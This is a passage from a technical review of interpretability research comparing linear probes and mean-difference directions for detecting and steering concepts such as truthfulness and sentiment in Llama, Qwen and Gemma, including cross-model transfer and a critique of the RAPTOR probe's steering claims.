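2. At each strength, they measured the effect on the concept, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence that steering caused on 200 neutral sentences.
3. They estimated each direction's effect at a common divergence by interpolating between strengths. This budget was the divergence that m caused at one moderate strength.

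The table gives the best λ for each purpose, or a range where several values were indistinguishable from the best one in the data. The last two columns give the steering effect at λ = τ as a share of m's effect.

| Concept and model | Best AUROC | Best λ for probing | Best λ for steering | Effect at τ | Effect at τ, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.960 | τ–3τ | 316τ | 21% | 29% |
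| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.961 | τ | 100τ–316τ | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.968 | 0.3τ–τ | 32τ | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.981 | 3τ | 32τ | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.966 | 3τ | 32τ | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.978 | τ | 10τ–32τ | 100% | 54% |

In all six cases in the main experiment, the direction that steered best was closer to m than the direction that probed best. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe had only 21 to 64% of the effect of steering with m, compared with 99 to 111% for sentiment. The sentiment figures were higher because the best probes for Llama and Qwen were at 3τ, where steering was stronger than at τ.

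Directions at the probe end of the family disturbed neutral text less than m did at the same length, so the budget allowed them 1.3 to 1.5 times the strength. The probe's weaker effect therefore wasn't due to a stricter limit on strength. But these directions had a cosine with m of only 0.25 to 0.46, so Sadeghi and Becker tried predicting each direction's effect by assuming that only its component along m affects the model. For a cosine of 0.25 and 1.3 times the strength, the predicted effect is about 33% of m's. Across the family, the predictions correlated with the measured curves at 0.91 to 1.00, although they were too low for Gemma and for some sentiment directions.

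This fits the first two outputs in the table of invented examples better than the third. If the later layers of Llama and Qwen subtracted noise the way the truthfulness probe does, steering along the probe should have worked well. Those layers may combine the activations differently, or the probe may partly fit chance patterns in its sample, because there were fewer examples than coordinates.

### Matched texts, other layers and other models

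In the main experiment, Sadeghi and Becker applied the probe to different texts from the ones they used for steering. For sentiment, they applied the probe to up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only 24 words and the closing phrase. They repeated the experiment with the same text format for probing and steering.

The best directions for steering were still closer to m in all six cases, but for sentiment the effect at τ fell to between 22 and 54% of the effect of m. The best λ for probing also rose, to 32τ in Llama, so the effect at τ isn't quite that of the best probe. In the main experiment, an intermediate direction chosen on half the held-out reviews steered 27 to 56% more strongly than m on the other half. With matched texts, this apparent advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen.

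The 130% for truthfulness in Gemma is also less impressive because it is measured against a weaker baseline. Removing an instruction from the prompt cut the effect of m from 0.56 to 0.19.

A sweep over ten layers gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best range for steering was closer to m than the best range for probing was. The exception was an early layer of Llama where m didn't steer truthfulness at all. The rule for this comparison allowed the two ranges to overlap, but they were completely separate in 55 combinations. Some of the other effects were also very small. In Llama, for example, m changed the truthfulness margin by 0.33 at the main layer and by 0.01 near the end of the network. The sweep therefore supports the general ordering better than it supports any particular choice of λ.

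Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions between models. Using neutral text, they fitted a linear map (plus a constant) from each model's activations to every other model's. A steering vector is a change to the first model's activations, so they applied the map to it directly. A probe turns an activation into a score, so they mapped the second model's activations back to the first model and applied the probe there, which amounts to multiplying the probe by the transpose of the reverse map.

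Whether a direction is transferred between models as a probe or as a steering vector greatly affects how well it works. Llama's truthfulness probe reached 89% of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probe when it was transferred to Gemma as a probe, but 10% when it was transferred as a steering vector. Gemma's mean difference reached 62% of the steering effect of Llama's own when it was transferred to Llama as a steering vector, but had a slight effect in the wrong direction when it was transferred as a probe.

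Across twelve combinations of concept and model pair, transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC, and transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93% of the steering effect. The probe kept the larger share in eleven of the twelve. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because an AUROC near 1 barely drops when the classes move closer together. When Sadeghi and Becker converted AUROC to the gap between the classes in standard deviations, probes kept 65 to 79% and had the larger share in nine cases. The maps also fitted the concept texts worse than neutral text, which may explain part of the steering loss. Nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive by criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

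They list three further limits. The main results cover one layer in each of three models. The steering measures are changes in likelihood, so a larger effect needn't mean more correct answers. The family contains only directions computed from a formula, so a logistic probe trained in the usual way could behave differently.

A third concept, "unknown" from the previous section, gives another reason for caution, because the probe's direction steered about as well as m in two of the three models. Among the questions where a model's wrong answers varied, steering along the probe's direction increased declined answers by 32 percentage points in Llama, 28 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The increases with m were 44, 30 and 18 points.

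### Steering with a tuned probe

Gao and colleagues designed RAPTOR, their tuned logistic probe, partly for steering. They counted steering as successful if the probe's own probability for the concept rose to at least 0.9999, or fell to at most 0.0001 when steering away. They report a 100% success rate by this measure in all eight settings they tested, including steering towards and away from hate speech, sarcasm and positive sentiment.

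Arithmetic guarantees that result. Adding αv, where v is the probe's weight vector w scaled to length one, raises the probe's score by α‖w‖. If the score is −2 and w has length 1.5, a strength of 7.5 raises the score to 9.25, a probability of 0.9999. Gao and colleagues calculate the strength from this relationship. Adding a random vector would also raise the score this much at some strength, unless the vector were exactly perpendicular to w.

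*What if This Modified That?* (2021) explains why this is weak evidence. If an edit changes the probe's output but not the model's, the probe may be using information in the activations that the model doesn't use. One of RAPTOR's own examples shows how much the two outputs can differ. After being steered towards hate speech, the model wrote, "Understanding diverse perspectives fosters a richer and more inclusive society."

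Gao and colleagues recognise that success on the probe doesn't guarantee good text, and they ran a separate test on movie reviews. A language model rated the target sentiment of each text from 1 to 10 without being told which method had produced it. The average was 1.74 without steering, 2.14 with an earlier method that represents a concept as a distribution of directions, and 2.88 with RAPTOR. Only 160 of the 300 cases had valid texts for every method. The probe steers sentiment somewhat, which agrees with Sadeghi and Becker's main result for that concept. The test didn't include the mean difference, which is the simplest alternative, so we can't tell whether RAPTOR steers better or worse than that.

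### Weak steering and poor detection

A probe that steers weakly may still read a feature that the network uses, because the discriminant can be the filter and the mean difference the pattern for the same feature. An analyst who steered Llama only with the truthfulness probe would see little change and might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the feature. Steering with the pattern as well would help avoid this mistake. If neither direction steers the model, the network may really not use the feature at that layer, as with the brightness probe in the first section. If the pattern does steer it, the analyst still has to check that the pattern doesn't include correlated features.

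A direction that separates the classes poorly can also steer the model. Gemma's mean difference had an AUROC of only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, yet it steered both. As an invented example, suppose a concept raises h₁ by 1 and h₂ by 3, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 20, and the output is simply h₁. The mean difference is (1, 3), and adding it raises the output by 1, the full difference between the classes. But it is almost useless as a detector, with an AUROC of 0.55, because the noise in h₂ dominates its score. Reading h₁ alone gives 0.92. Sadeghi and Becker found that Gemma's mean difference likewise has a large component that neither detects nor steers the concept.

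An analyst can use one direction to choose when to steer and the other to steer. For "unknown", Sadeghi and Becker used the probe to choose which questions to steer and the mean difference to steer them. They compared this with steering every question, at a strength that made the model decline as many questions it had been answering correctly as selective steering did. Among questions where the model's wrong answers varied, selective steering raised the share declined by 29 points in Llama, 25 in Qwen and 17 in Gemma, compared with 25, 12 and 15 when every question was steered. The probe wasn't essential, because selecting questions by how uncertain the model was about the first token of its answer worked about as well overall, and better in Llama.
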